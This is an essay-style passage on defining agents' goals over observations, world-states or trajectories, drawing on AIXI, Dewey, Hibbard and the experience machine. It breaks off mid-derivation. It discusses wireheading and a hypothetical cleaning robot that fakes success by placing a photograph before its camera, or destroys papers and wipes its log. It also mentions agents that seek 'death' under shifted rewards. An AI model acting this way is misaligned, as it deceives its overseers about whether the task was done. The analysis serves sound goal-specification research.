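# Whether an agent's goals should be defined over observations, world-states or whole trajectories

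## What a goal can be defined over

A utility function assigns a number to each way things might turn out, with higher numbers for the ways that an agent, or its designer, prefers. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to describe rational choice, and computer scientists use them, along with the closely related reward functions, to specify an artificial agent's goals. The set of things a utility function scores is called its domain. For an agent that acts over time, the function could score what reaches the agent's sensors, or the state of the world, whether or not any sensor registers it. It could also score the whole course of events, so that two routes to the same end result may differ in value.

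What a goal is defined over affects what an agent has reason to do. For example, an agent whose goal is defined over its own sensor readings may gain from wireheading, which means raising the signal that measures success without achieving what the signal should track.

### The agent and its environment

Formal work on the question starts from a loop in which an agent and an environment take turns. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, give a clean version of it. The environment is always in some state. The agent acts, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives an observation that depends on that state. Write $s_t$ for the world-state at time $t$, $a_t$ for the action that leads to it, and $o_t$ for the observation that follows:

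$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, a_t), \qquad o_t = g(s_t).$$

The function $g$ is a filter that may discard nearly everything. For example, a camera above a floor shows the floor but not the contents of a closed drawer. Russell and Subramanian keep $f$ and $g$ deterministic for simplicity, but both become probability distributions if chance is involved.

This loop produces two kinds of record. The *interaction history* is the sequence of actions and observations exchanged between agent and environment, $h_t = a_1 o_1 a_2 o_2 \dots a_t o_t$. The *trajectory* is the sequence of actions and actual states, including hidden ones, $\tau = s_0 a_1 s_1 a_2 \dots a_T s_T$. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that assigns an action to every possible interaction history. Even when the goal concerns hidden states, the policy must choose actions from histories because the agent has no other information. If $u$ scores trajectories,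 the value of a policy is the expected score of the trajectory it produces, $V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[u(\tau) \mid \pi]$.

The choice of model can limit what a goal can be defined over. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, the agent sees the state directly, and the state contains all the information relevant to predicting the next state and reward. Scoring observations is then equivalent to scoring states, which is perhaps why textbooks can pass over the distinction. A partially observable Markov decision process, as *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, gives the agent only an observation instead of the state. Other models leave out states altogether. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) defines an environment as a probability distribution over the next observation, given the history and the latest action, so a goal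 in that formalism can't be defined over world-states.

A *reward* is a number that arrives, or that someone computes, at each time step. In AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, the environment sends the reward alongside the observation. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give its decision rule: AIXI considers every computable environment that fits the record so far, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected total of future rewards. Reward of this kind is one more input, and it makes sense to count it as part of the observation. A *Markov reward* is different, because it is a function $r(s,a)$ of the current state and action (or of the state alone), which the designer then sums over time, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ that shrinks later terms:

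$$\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_{t+1}).$$

The loop is also an idealisation. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like AIXI "dualistic" because these agents stand outside their environment and interact with it only through fixed channels. A real robot is made of the same material as the room it works in, and its camera is an object that a hand can cover.

A utility function can express the designer's goal or the agent's own. Russell and Subramanian treat utility as external to the agent. It defines the designer's problem, and the agent's program need not represent it. Much of the later literature concerns agents that do represent the function and use it to plan. The same domain can be harmless when a designer uses the function to evaluate an agent but cause problems when an agent uses it to plan, so it helps to know which use an author means.

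### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem leaves open

The usual justification for giving an agent a utility function at all is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability attached to each. Write $L \preceq M$ when the agent finds lottery $M$ at least as good as lottery $L$. The theorem has four conditions:

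- Completeness: for any two lotteries, $L \preceq M$ or $M \preceq L$.
- Transitivity: if $L \preceq M$ and $M \preceq N$, then $L \preceq N$.
- Continuity: if $L \preceq M \preceq N$, some mixture of $L$ and $N$ is exactly as good as $M$.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into both $L$ and $M$, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the agent prefers.

An agent meets these conditions exactly when there is a function $u$ on outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected $u$. The proof constructs $u$ by assigning 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. Any other outcome gets the value $p$ for which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble that yields the best with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example with holidays. If someone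 ranks Amsterdam below Bangkok below Cardiff, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. Only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so $a u + b$ represents the same preferences as $u$ for any positive $a$ and any $b$.

The sizes of the gaps between values matter, as an umbrella example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows. Suppose rain has probability 0.6. If carrying the umbrella is worth 5, getting wet 0 and walking dry without it 10, then taking the umbrella has the higher expected value, 5 against 4. If the values are instead 4, 2 and 8, their order is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home has the higher expected value, 4.4 against 4.

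The theorem takes the set of outcomes as given and places almost no limit on what belongs in it. An outcome could be a camera image, the condition of a room on Friday evening, or a year of someone's life in full detail. In the umbrella example, an outcome is formally a set of possibilities, and "dry, but I lied to get the umbrella" qualifies just as "dry" does. So even if a coherent agent must maximise expected utility, it need not care about end results, or about states of the world at all.

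Philosophers disagree about how finely to describe outcomes. Suppose a buyer compares cars A and B mainly on speed, B and C on safety, and A and C on beauty, and ends up preferring B to A, C to B and A to C. Larry Temkin sees no reason why such preferences should be transitive. John Broome replies that a fully specified option cannot change its value merely because the alternatives change, so if the context of choice makes a difference to the option, its description should include that context. Broome's reply is reasonable, and trajectory utilities depend on something like it, because they include in the outcome things that a coarser description omits. But the more an outcome includes, the less the four conditions rule out, and in the limit any behaviour maximises some utility.

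### A cleaning robot with three plans

Suppose a robot must leave a room clean by the end of the day, and a camera pointed at the floor takes a final picture to check. The robot is considering three plans. Under Plan 1, it scrubs the floor. Under Plan 2, it leaves the dirt and puts a photograph of a clean room in front of the lens. Under Plan 3, it scrubs the floor, destroys the owner's papers in the process, and then replaces them with exact copies.

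Consider three simple utility functions. The first gives 1 if the final image shows a clean floor. The second gives 1 if, at the final moment, the floor is clean and the papers are in place. The third is the same as the second, but subtracts a penalty $c$ between 0 and 1 if the robot destroyed any papers along the way.

| Plan | Utility on the final image | Utility on the final state | Utility on the trajectory |
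|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scrub the floor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Photograph before the lens | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Scrub, destroy papers, copy them | 1 | 1 | 1 − c |

The function on images ranks all three plans equally. The function on final states ranks Plans 1 and 3 equally, and both above Plan 2. The function on trajectories ranks Plan 1 first, Plan 3 second and Plan 2 last.

All three plans lead to the same final image, so any utility function that depends only on that image must give them the same score, whatever numbers it assigns. No such function can represent the preferences of an owner who prefers Plan 1 to Plan 2, even if those preferences satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions on a richer set of outcomes.

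A trajectory determines its final state, and in the deterministic model the state determines the image. Any utility on final images can therefore be rewritten as a utility on final states, and any utility on final states as a utility on trajectories, but the reverse does not hold in general. A trajectory utility can assign different values to Plan 1 and Plan 3, but it need not. With $c = 0$ it ties them, and with $c$ above 1 it ranks the copied papers below the dirty floor. A richer domain permits more distinctions, but the designer must still decide which of them matter.

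### Which variable, and how time enters

The example varies two things at once. Moving from images to states changes the *variable* that the function scores. Moving from final states to trajectories keeps the world as the subject and changes how *time* enters. The two choices are independent, and every combination makes sense:

| | Final moment only | Sum over moments | Whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
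| Observations | The last image shows a clean floor | The number of images that show a clean floor | The footage shows the floor becoming clean, with no gap |
| World-states | The floor is clean at the end | The number of moments at which it is clean | The floor ends up clean and the original papers survive throughout |

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) uses a function $u$ to score interaction histories and a separate discount function $w$ to set how much weight each future time step carries. One could replace $u$ with a function of states and leave $w$ unchanged.

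Confusing the two choices leads to mistakes about what a domain can do. In the robot example, a utility function that takes only a state can still distinguish Plan 3 from Plan 1 if the owner applies it at every moment and adds up the scores. Suppose each moment scores one point if the floor is clean and the papers are on the desk. Plan 3 scores nothing while the papers are missing, so if the cleaning takes equally long, it finishes behind Plan 1. Adding up the scores only partly solves the problem, because the robot loses very few points if it makes the copies quickly. An owner who objects to the destruction itself must penalise the act or score the sequence as a whole.

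For some tasks, it is natural to define utility as a sum over time. Russell and Subramanian's example is a machine that reads addresses and drops letters into bins. Each letter is a separate episode, the next arrives at random, and the utility of a day's work is the sum over letters. To make utility additive, they split the environment's state into a part that affects what happens next and a part that records the value of what the machine has already done. Designers can often turn a goal about the past into a goal about the current state by adding such a record to the state, and much of the disagreement over whether to define goals over states or trajectories is about whether this is legitimate.

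The forum post *Utility versus Reward function* shows that a sum of rewards and a utility on a whole course of events are interchangeable if the agent knows the number of steps in advance. The post defines reward functions over the interaction history so far, and utility functions over complete "worlds", each of which contains everything the agent has observed. To convert rewards into a utility, one gives each world the total of the rewards along its history. To convert a utility into rewards, one fixes any reference policy and rewards the agent at each step with the change in expected utility, calculated on the assumption that the agent will follow the reference policy from then on. These rewards telescope, so their total equals the final expected utility minus a constant, and an agent that maximizes them chooses the same policies as one that maximizes the utility.

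The recipe can fail if the run has no last step. Suppose utility is 1 if the agent chooses action A forever and 0 if it ever chooses B, and take "always choose B" as the reference policy. Expected utility under that policy is zero after every history, so every reward is zero and the reward-maximiser has no reason to choose A. A better reference policy fixes this case, but over a finite run any reference policy would have worked. The equivalence also needs exact probabilities, which no real agent can compute. The rewards may depend on everything that has happened so far. The tight restriction on goals comes from requiring *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the present state and action, and not from summing rewards over time.

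### Terms that change meaning between authors

"History" is the most confusing term. It can mean the agent's record, $h_t$, or the succession of states that the world goes through, and these differ whenever something happens that the agent doesn't observe. A reader of *Utility versus Reward function* raised a case where the difference matters. One world is better than another, but the only way to reach it is to kill everyone and replace them with happier people. The reader suggested that if utility depends only on the present state, the agent should do this and erase its memory of having done so. Another commenter answered that utility could depend on the entire history of states rather than on the agent's memory of it, and the reader withdrew the point. The same distinction applies to the copied papers. Suppose the robot keeps a log that counts as part of the room's final state. A state-based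 utility could then use the log to penalise Plan 3, but only until the robot wipes it. A penalty on the trajectory would still apply after the log was wiped.

The meanings of the other terms also vary. *Agents and Devices* (2018) uses "trajectory" for a sequence of actions and observations, which we called an interaction history above, and sums a score over its successive stages. Decision theorists use "state" for whatever the chooser can't control, such as whether it rains, and call the combined result of act and state an "outcome". In the agent loop, by contrast, the world-state includes things the agent has changed, such as a floor the robot has cleaned.

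Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, uses "observation-utility function" for a utility function that, despite its name, is defined over complete interaction histories, including actions. Plans 1 and 2 can produce identical images, but the robot's record of Plan 2 also contains the command that put the photograph in front of the lens. Dewey's kind of function can therefore score Plan 2 lower than Plan 1 even when the images are identical, which a function of observations alone cannot do. But the record contains only the motor command, not its effect. Whether an arm movement covered the lens or wiped the floor depends on where things were in the room, so whoever writes the function has to use beliefs about hidden states to decide which commands should score low.

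## The case for goals over what the agent observes

An agent chooses its actions using only its interaction history, so it must treat any two situations that have produced the same history alike, whatever its goal is about. People who define goals over observations start from this fact. When Heinisch proposed giving AIXI a utility function tied to patterns in its environment, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, a commenter asked how a machine with only sensory data could tell real utility from apparent utility.

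A second reason is that the designer needs to know less in advance. To specify a goal about clean floors, the designer must define what counts as a floor and hope that the agent's model of the world includes floors. A goal about incoming data avoids both problems, because the designer knows the format of the data before the agent starts running. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) uses the complete interaction history in place of a world-state. His theory therefore doesn't need to assume that the environment is Markov or that the agent can observe everything relevant. It assumes only that some computable probability distribution generates the observations. AIXI does model the world, but any ontology is implicit in the programs it uses for prediction, as Hutter (2012) explains in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

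### Rewards inside the observations

AIXI's objective is the expected sum of the rewards contained in its future observations. Write $r(o_t)$ for the reward contained in observation $o_t$, and let $m$ be the last step of the agent's life. At step $k$, AIXI chooses

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k}\dots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m}\big[r(o_k)+\dots+r(o_m)\big]\sum_{q:\,q(a_1\dots a_m)=o_1\dots o_m}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

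The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over all programs $q$ that print the observations $o_1\dots o_m$ when given the actions $a_1\dots a_m$. Each program is a hypothesis about the environment. A program $\ell(q)$ bits long has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so ten extra bits cut its weight by a factor of about a thousand. The bracket adds up the rewards from now until step $m$. The maximisations and sums alternate because the agent will choose each later action after seeing the observations that precede that action.

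AIXI doesn't know in advance what causes reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that it treats every computable reward function as a hypothesis, just as it does every computable way the environment might behave. This helps a designer who can recognise success but can't define it. For example, a teacher who can't define good housekeeping can still press a reward button when she sees it. Hutter points out that, outside special cases, we know neither the right utility function nor the environment beforehand. In chess, the environment can send a reward of 1 after each win and 0 otherwise, and the agent has to work out how the pieces affect the reward.

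The bracketed sum in AIXI's formula contains rewards but no actions or hidden states, so AIXI's goal is an observation-only utility. It gives the same score to any two futures with the same rewards, however those rewards came about.

### Dewey's utility over the whole record

Dewey keeps AIXI's way of planning and replaces the sum of rewards with a function $U$ of the complete interaction history. In the notation above, the rule becomes

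$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k}\dots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m}U(a_1o_1\dots a_mo_m)\sum_{q:\,q(a_1\dots a_m)=o_1\dots o_m}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

This defines an agent with an observation-utility function. $U$ is part of the agent's decision rule, whereas in AIXI the environment supplies the reward. Dewey proposed it because a reward-maximiser has reason to alter its surroundings to obtain reward, whether or not it does what its designers wanted.

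The old objective is a special case of the new one, since, as Heinisch notes, setting $U$ equal to the total reward recovers AIXI. The more general objective requires someone to specify $U$ before the agent starts, while a teacher with a reward button can decide what to reward along the way. Heinisch calls writing the utility function strictly harder than supplying rewards, but also strictly safer. "Strictly safer" goes too far, because setting $U$ equal to the total reward produces exactly the agent that Dewey worried about, so any added safety has to come from the choice of $U$.

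Nobody could write $U$ as a table. Hutter considers an agent that lives for about $2^{32}$ steps and has around $2^{65536}$ possible combinations of action and input at each step, so almost none of the possible complete histories ever occur, and none occurs twice. $U$ must therefore be a rule that extracts something meaningful from the history.

Dewey proposed the *value learner*, an agent that starts out uncertain which utility function is right and learns about it, provided its designers specify what counts as evidence. Its goal is also defined over interaction histories. If it gives each candidate $U_i$ a probability that depends on the history $h$, it scores $h$ by $\sum_i P(U_i\mid h)\,U_i(h)$, which is a function of $h$.

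### How a history can stand in for the world

The strongest argument for defining goals over histories is that little is lost by doing so, even for someone who cares only about the world. Suppose an owner has written down a state-based utility $u(s)$, where $s$ is the state of the room at the end of the day. Suppose also that the agent has a prior, meaning a probability distribution over how the environment might begin and how it might respond to actions. For each complete history $h$, these two ingredients determine the average utility of the states that could lie behind it:

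$$\bar u(h)=\mathbb{E}[u(s)\mid h]=\sum_s P(s\mid h)\,u(s).$$

This $\bar u$ is the *induced history utility*. Its argument is an interaction history, so it is an observation-utility function in Dewey's sense. For any policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}[u(s)\mid\pi]=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\,\mathbb{E}[u(s)\mid h]=\mathbb{E}[\bar u(h)\mid\pi].$$

The first equality is the law of total expectation, which means that an overall average equals the properly weighted average of the group averages. Strictly, the middle expression should contain $\mathbb{E}[u(s)\mid h,\pi]$, but we can drop $\pi$ because the agent picks each action using only the history and perhaps a coin toss. Once we know the history, including the actions taken, knowing the policy adds no information about hidden states. Every policy therefore has the same value under $u$ and under $\bar u$, so the best policies are also the same.

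To see this at work, give the cleaning robot an accurate camera. Scrubbing leaves the floor clean with probability 0.9. The photograph always yields an image of a clean room but leaves the dirt. Three records are possible:

| Record | Probability under that plan | Observation-only utility | Induced history utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrub, then an image of a clean floor | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Scrub, then an image of a dirty floor | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
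| Photograph, then an image of a clean floor | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under the observation-only utility, scrubbing is worth 0.9 and the photograph is worth 1, so the robot uses the photograph. Under the induced history utility, scrubbing is worth 0.9 and the photograph is worth 0, the same values as under the owner's utility on states.

With a worse camera, the induced scores become fractions, but the totals don't change. Suppose the camera misreports one clean floor in ten and one dirty floor in ten. After scrubbing, the camera shows a clean floor with probability 0.82, and the floor is then clean with probability 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99. It shows a dirty floor with probability 0.18, and the floor is then clean with probability 0.09/0.18, or one half. Scrubbing is still worth 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9.

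The agent never has to find out what $s$ was. Suppose the owner cares whether the floor is still clean the next morning, after the robot has switched off for good. The robot's record of the evening still implies some probability of a clean floor in the morning, perhaps a higher one if the robot shut the door to keep out a muddy dog. The robot can shut the door for that reason, even though it will never observe the result. The same derivation works for a trajectory utility, with the whole trajectory $\tau$ in place of $s$.

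Some people who reject observation-only goals also use this construction. *Model-based Utility Functions* proposes that an agent should learn a model of its environment and compute utility from the model's internal states. But the agent can't see those states either, so the paper computes a history's utility by averaging over the possible sequences of internal states, weighting each by its probability given the history. Formally, this is a utility function on interaction histories, so the dispute is partly about how designers should specify the function and less about what it takes as input.

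Planners for partially observable problems rely on the same averaging. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) applies techniques from operations research to choosing actions when the state is hidden. In the standard method, the planner keeps a probability for each possible state, and the reward for this set of beliefs is the average reward of the states, weighted by probability. The agent can't earn reward just by choosing to believe that things are going well, because the model and the record determine its beliefs. If the model is right, the average is the true expected reward. *BADDr* (2022) extends the idea to problems where the agent doesn't know the environment's dynamics. It converts them into problems whose states are histories, and each history's reward is the expected reward over the original states.

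### What the equivalence assumes

The record has to include the agent's actions. Suppose we delete the robot's commands and keep only the images from the accurate camera. The probability that a clean image means a clean floor then depends on how the robot behaves. It is 1 if the robot always scrubs, 0 if it always uses the photograph, and 0.45/0.95, or about 0.47, if it picks between them by tossing a fair coin. So no single score for the image is correct. Any fixed score that favours clean images makes the photograph the better plan, because the photograph produces clean images more reliably. A score that favours dirty images makes scrubbing better than the photograph, but it makes leaving both the floor and the lens alone better still.

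The prior also has to stay fixed. Ordinary learning is fine, since $\bar u(h)$ already takes account of everything in the record, but problems arise if the agent starts to consider a possibility that the original prior ruled out. Suppose the designer computed $\bar u$ assuming that raising the arm only dusts a lamp, and the robot later adopts a model in which raising the arm covers the lens. The robot will plan with the new model but score the results with the old one, so it may cover the lens and count the floor as clean.

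Even a fixed prior guarantees only that the two utilities lead to the same actions, which may be poor ones. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reviews results showing that, for some choices of universal prior, AIXI never converges to optimal behaviour. An agent with such a prior would make the same mistakes whether its designer defined the goal over states or over histories.

Finally, someone must already have specified $u(s)$, which is hard for reasons that belong to the case for state-based goals. *BADDr* explicitly assumes that the reward function on states is given, although its agent has to learn the dynamics. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use both of the main arguments for observation-based goals, because no single function in the example has both advantages. A reward signal needs no theory of what the world is made of, but if the signal comes from the image,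 it favours the photograph. The induced history utility favours scrubbing, but only because whoever computed it had a theory of floors, lenses and photographs.

The two formulations can also differ in important ways even when their expected utilities are equal. The forum post *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* points out that converting rewards the agent can't observe in this way changes its *Bayesian regret*, which is the gap between the utility the agent can expect and the utility that a reference agent, which knows the true environment from the start, can expect. Suppose a robot must store papers in one of two identical boxes, only one of which is fireproof, and will never learn which. It can expect a utility of 1/2, while the reference agent gets 1, so the regret is 1/2. After the conversion, either choice scores 1/2, because nothing the robot observes reveals which box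 is fireproof. The reference agent therefore also gets 1/2, and the regret is 0. The robot's best actions are the same in both versions, but the converted problem hides how much utility it loses by not knowing which box is fireproof. The conversion also makes the reward function more complex, which matters if the agent has to learn or compute it.

### When a predicted history breaks off

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI from sums of rewards to general utilities over interaction histories, partly because designers may want to specify an agent's goal directly rather than build an agent that pursues reward. They run into a problem when the utility is defined only on complete histories, because AIXI's hypotheses don't always provide complete histories to evaluate.

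The difficulty comes from using programs as hypotheses. A program might print forty observations and then compute forever without printing the forty-first. No algorithm can identify all such programs, so AIXI has to keep them in its mixture, and the probabilities of the possible next observations may add up to less than 1. For example, after some action the mixture might give a bright image probability 0.6 and a dark image 0.3, with 0.1 unaccounted for. If $\nu(h)$ is the probability that the environment produces the observations in $h$ when the agent takes the actions in $h$, the missing amount for a next action $a$ is

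$$\nu(h)-\sum_o\nu(h\,a\,o)\ \ge\ 0.$$

One can treat this missing probability as the agent's chance of death. The history then stops, and the designer must specify what a history that stops is worth. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves that, for a reward-maximiser, dying in this sense is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is always zero. An agent that knows its environment therefore tries to avoid death if its rewards lie between 0 and 1, but seeks it if the same rewards are shifted to lie between −1 and 0.

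That result is consistent with the rule that adding a constant to a utility function leaves preferences unchanged. The shift lowers the reward for every step the agent lives through but not for the steps after its death, so it takes more away from long histories than from short ones.

Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the death reading with a "perilous" environment. At every step the agent chooses action 1, which pays a reward of 1, or action 2, which pays 2 but ends the interaction with probability 1/2. The reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$. The safe policy always takes action 1, and its value is

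$$\sum_{t\ge1}2^{-t}\cdot1=1.$$

The risky policy always takes action 2. It collects the reward at step $t$ only if the interaction has survived $t$ gambles, which has probability $2^{-t}$, so its value is

$$\sum_{t\ge1}2^{-t}\cdot2^{-t}\cdot2=\frac{2}{3}.$$

The safe policy has the higher value. But if we subtract 2 from every reward, the risky policy does, at 0 compared with −1, as we would expect from Martin et al.'s result.

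Wyeth and Hutter think it just as natural to read the missing probability as ignorance. The hypothesis has stopped making predictions, but the world may continue, and the missing probability could belong to any continuation. The agent's beliefs therefore correspond to a set of probability distributions. To get a single value from this set, they use a Choquet integral, a form of averaging that works for probabilities that sum to less than one. For bounded utilities, it equals the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set, so an agent that uses it assumes the worst continuation.

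In the perilous environment, this changes which policy is better. The only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step, which guarantees a total of 1. The risky policy gets an extra 1 at each step for which the hypothesis still makes a prediction. These extras add $\sum_t 4^{-t}=1/3$, so its value is 4/3, compared with 1 for the safe policy. If 0 were also a possible reward, the worst continuation would give no reward and the risky policy's value would be 2/3 again, even though this environment never gives a reward of 0. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the ignorance reading always gives AIXI's usual value when there are finitely many possible rewards, including 0 and no negative ones.

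A reward that the environment never gives determines whether the agent gambles, which is odd and gives some reason for caution about the pessimistic rule. Wyeth and Hutter are also cautious about it. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability corresponds to a real chance of death, and they concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism.

They also prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is *continuous*, meaning that the range of utilities still possible shrinks towards a single value as any history grows longer. A discounted sum of bounded rewards meets this condition because late rewards hardly matter. As an example of what can go wrong without it, they describe an agent that can collect a reward once, by taking a certain action, and gets $1-1/t$ if it first does so at step $t$. Waiting one more step always earns more, but waiting forever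 earns nothing, so no policy is optimal.

Continuity is sufficient but not necessary for an optimal policy to exist. *Utility versus Reward function* describes a utility that equals 1 only if the agent chooses A for ever. This utility is discontinuous, since a single B can bring it to 0 at any time, yet always choosing A is plainly optimal. Requiring continuity also excludes some goals that people might want. For example, "never destroy the owner's papers", scored 1 for perfect compliance and 0 for any breach over an endless future, is discontinuous for the same reason. To meet the condition, a designer would have to set a final date or make later breaches count for less.

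No program can compute AIXI's choices exactly, but a program may be able to approximate the value of a policy. A quantity is *lower semicomputable* if a program can produce better and better lower bounds that converge to it, though it never shows how close they are. Finally, Wyeth and Hutter prove that, on the ignorance reading, the value of the best policy is lower semicomputable if the environment's probabilities are lower semicomputable and the utility function is lower semicomputable, continuous and never negative. On the death reading, the value may not be lower semicomputable, for example when some rewards are negative.

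The practical gain from lower semicomputability is modest, because existing methods for approximating AIXI need only a weaker property, which allows successive estimates to move both up and down. Lower semicomputability does help to show that AIXI*tl*, a version of AIXI with limits on computing time and program length, converges. The probabilities often stop being lower semicomputable when the agent updates its beliefs on what it has seen so far, but a policy that maximises the pessimistic value at the start remains optimal at every later time, except on histories with probability zero.

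## The case for goals over states of the world

The cleaning robot's owner wants a clean floor, and she wants an image of one only as a sign that the floor is clean. Most human wants seem to be like this. Parents want their children to be safe when they are out of sight, and donors want distant strangers to have enough to eat. A hope can be about the world even if no future observation reveals whether it came true. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth 2020) gives the example of hoping that someone who went missing ten years ago is living happily somewhere, without ever expecting to find out.

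People who favour state-based goals conclude that a designer should start by writing down what she wants to be true of the world. An agent can act on such a goal without seeing the state, because the goal determines a utility for each history of actions and observations. But the designer still needs a way to write the goal down.

### The experience machine

The best-known argument that people want more than appearances is a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in 1974 and revised in 1989. In the later version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reproduces, a machine can give you any experience you like, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back. If you entered, you would stay for the rest of your life and forget that you had entered. Everyone else can use a machine too, so you needn't stay outside to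 help them.

Nozick used the experience machine to argue against the view that only how a life feels from the inside makes it good for the person living it. That view resembles an observation-only utility, since both must give the same score to two lives that feel identical from the inside. If people turn down a more pleasant life in the machine, the natural explanation is that they care about something besides their experiences.

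*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports that 66 of 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students (84%) chose reality over Nozick's machine. But people also tend to prefer whatever they already have, which psychologists call status quo bias. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) describes a study in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and only about 10% chose to swap. Entering Nozick's machine means giving up a familiar life, so the refusals might have little to do with valuing reality.

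The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by reversing the scenario. In his version, as The Chronicle of Higher Education recounts, a stranger tells you that your whole life has been a computer program and offers to unplug you. When the life outside was in a maximum-security prison cell, 3 of 24 readers chose reality. When it was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, readers split evenly. In a neutral version that stressed how unfamiliar the outside would be, 59% preferred to stay connected. Basil Smith later put a similar question to a more varied group in two countries, and 71% preferred to stay.

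The Monaco result is better evidence of status quo bias than the prison result, because half the readers turned down a life that was both real and attractive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the prison result, rounded to 13%, as evidence of the bias, but people would prefer a pleasant simulation to prison even without it.

Weijers tried to design a scenario with as little bias as possible. He asked students what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine and had enjoyed himself most there, and 55% chose the machine. This scenario differs from Nozick's in several ways, so the fall in support for reality from 84% to 45% doesn't measure status quo bias alone. An earlier trial, from 2011, comes closer. When the stranger had already divided his life between machine and reality, 75 of 124 students (60%) thought he should connect, compared with 45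 of 93 (48%) who read a version without that history. The difference of 12 percentage points had a one-tailed p-value of 0.051. Status quo bias therefore probably explains some of the preference for reality, but these figures don't show that it explains most of it.

The preference for a familiar life may not be irrational either. *Experience machine experiments* reports Smith's suggestion that De Brigard's readers wanted to keep their relationships, which could be sensible. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still argues that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain the refusals, and notes that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning in them.

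Other philosophers, including Crisp and Lin, remove the trade-off by comparing two lives that feel exactly the same, one real and one in a machine. When Rowland asked which of two equally pleasant lives a stranger should choose, more than 90% of respondents picked the real one. But he didn't give them the option of saying the lives were equally good, so someone who thinks reality probably doesn't matter could still have picked the real life in case it does, since the stranger would lose no pleasure by choosing it.

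These difficulties matter less for the choice of an agent's goal than for theories of well-being. Some people refused the machine because they had responsibilities to others, and one philosopher in a study by Löhr wrote that he or she could not ignore a husband and son. Researchers discount such answers because Nozick's question is only about what is good for the person who enters, but a designer should count them. Someone who stays outside for her son's sake wants him to have a mother around, and the mere experience of looking after him wouldn't satisfy that desire. Even in Weijers's least biased scenario, 45% chose reality. An observation-only utility can't represent a preference for a real life over a simulated one that feels the same. A state-based utility can, and it can also represent a preference for the machine, because a person's experiences are part of the state of the world.

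### Utility on the states of a learned model

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard starts with an example from his own life. While he was writing, his dogs were out of sight, but he was confident that they were resting in the kitchen. He cared about how they were and judged this from his mental model of the house. He proposes that an artificial agent should do the same, in three steps.

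**Infer a model.** Each candidate model is a program $q$ that may use chance. Let $P(h\mid q)$ be the probability that $q$ produces the observations in the interaction history $h$, given the actions in $h$. If $q$ outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does, then the observations 1, 0, 1 have probability $0.8\times0.2\times0.8=0.128$. The agent picks the program with the best combination of fit and brevity:

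$$\lambda(h)=\arg\max_q P(h\mid q)\,2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

If programs have the same prior weights as in AIXI, then $q_0=\lambda(h)$ is, by Bayes' theorem, the most probable program given the history. Hibbard's agent keeps only this program, whereas AIXI averages over all the programs that fit the history.

**The agent infers the model's internal states.** The program $q_0$ usually contains variables that the agent doesn't observe. For a possible sequence $z$ of their values, the agent computes $P(z\mid h,q_0)$, the probability of $z$ under $q_0$ given what the agent has done and seen.

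**Average the utility.** The designer's utility $u_{q_0}(h,z)$ scores the internal states together with the history. The utility of the history is the average

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h,z).$$

The agent can't use this utility until it has a model, so Hibbard first gives it a training utility that motivates it to learn about its environment. After $M$ steps, he switches it to the utility above.

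The simpler of his two examples has a true-or-false variable $s$ that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. The agent has a sensor that displays $s$, and a switch that makes the sensor display whatever the agent chooses. At each step the agent guesses the next value of $s$, and it scores 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise. The guess made one step before time $t$ is $g_{t-1}$.

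During training the agent can discover that $s$ and the sensor reading are different things. If it overrides the sensor for a step or two and then stops, the earlier reading usually comes back, so something other than the sensor must have stored it. The best model therefore includes a separate variable for $s$. Once the designer's utility is attached to that variable, the average above reduces to

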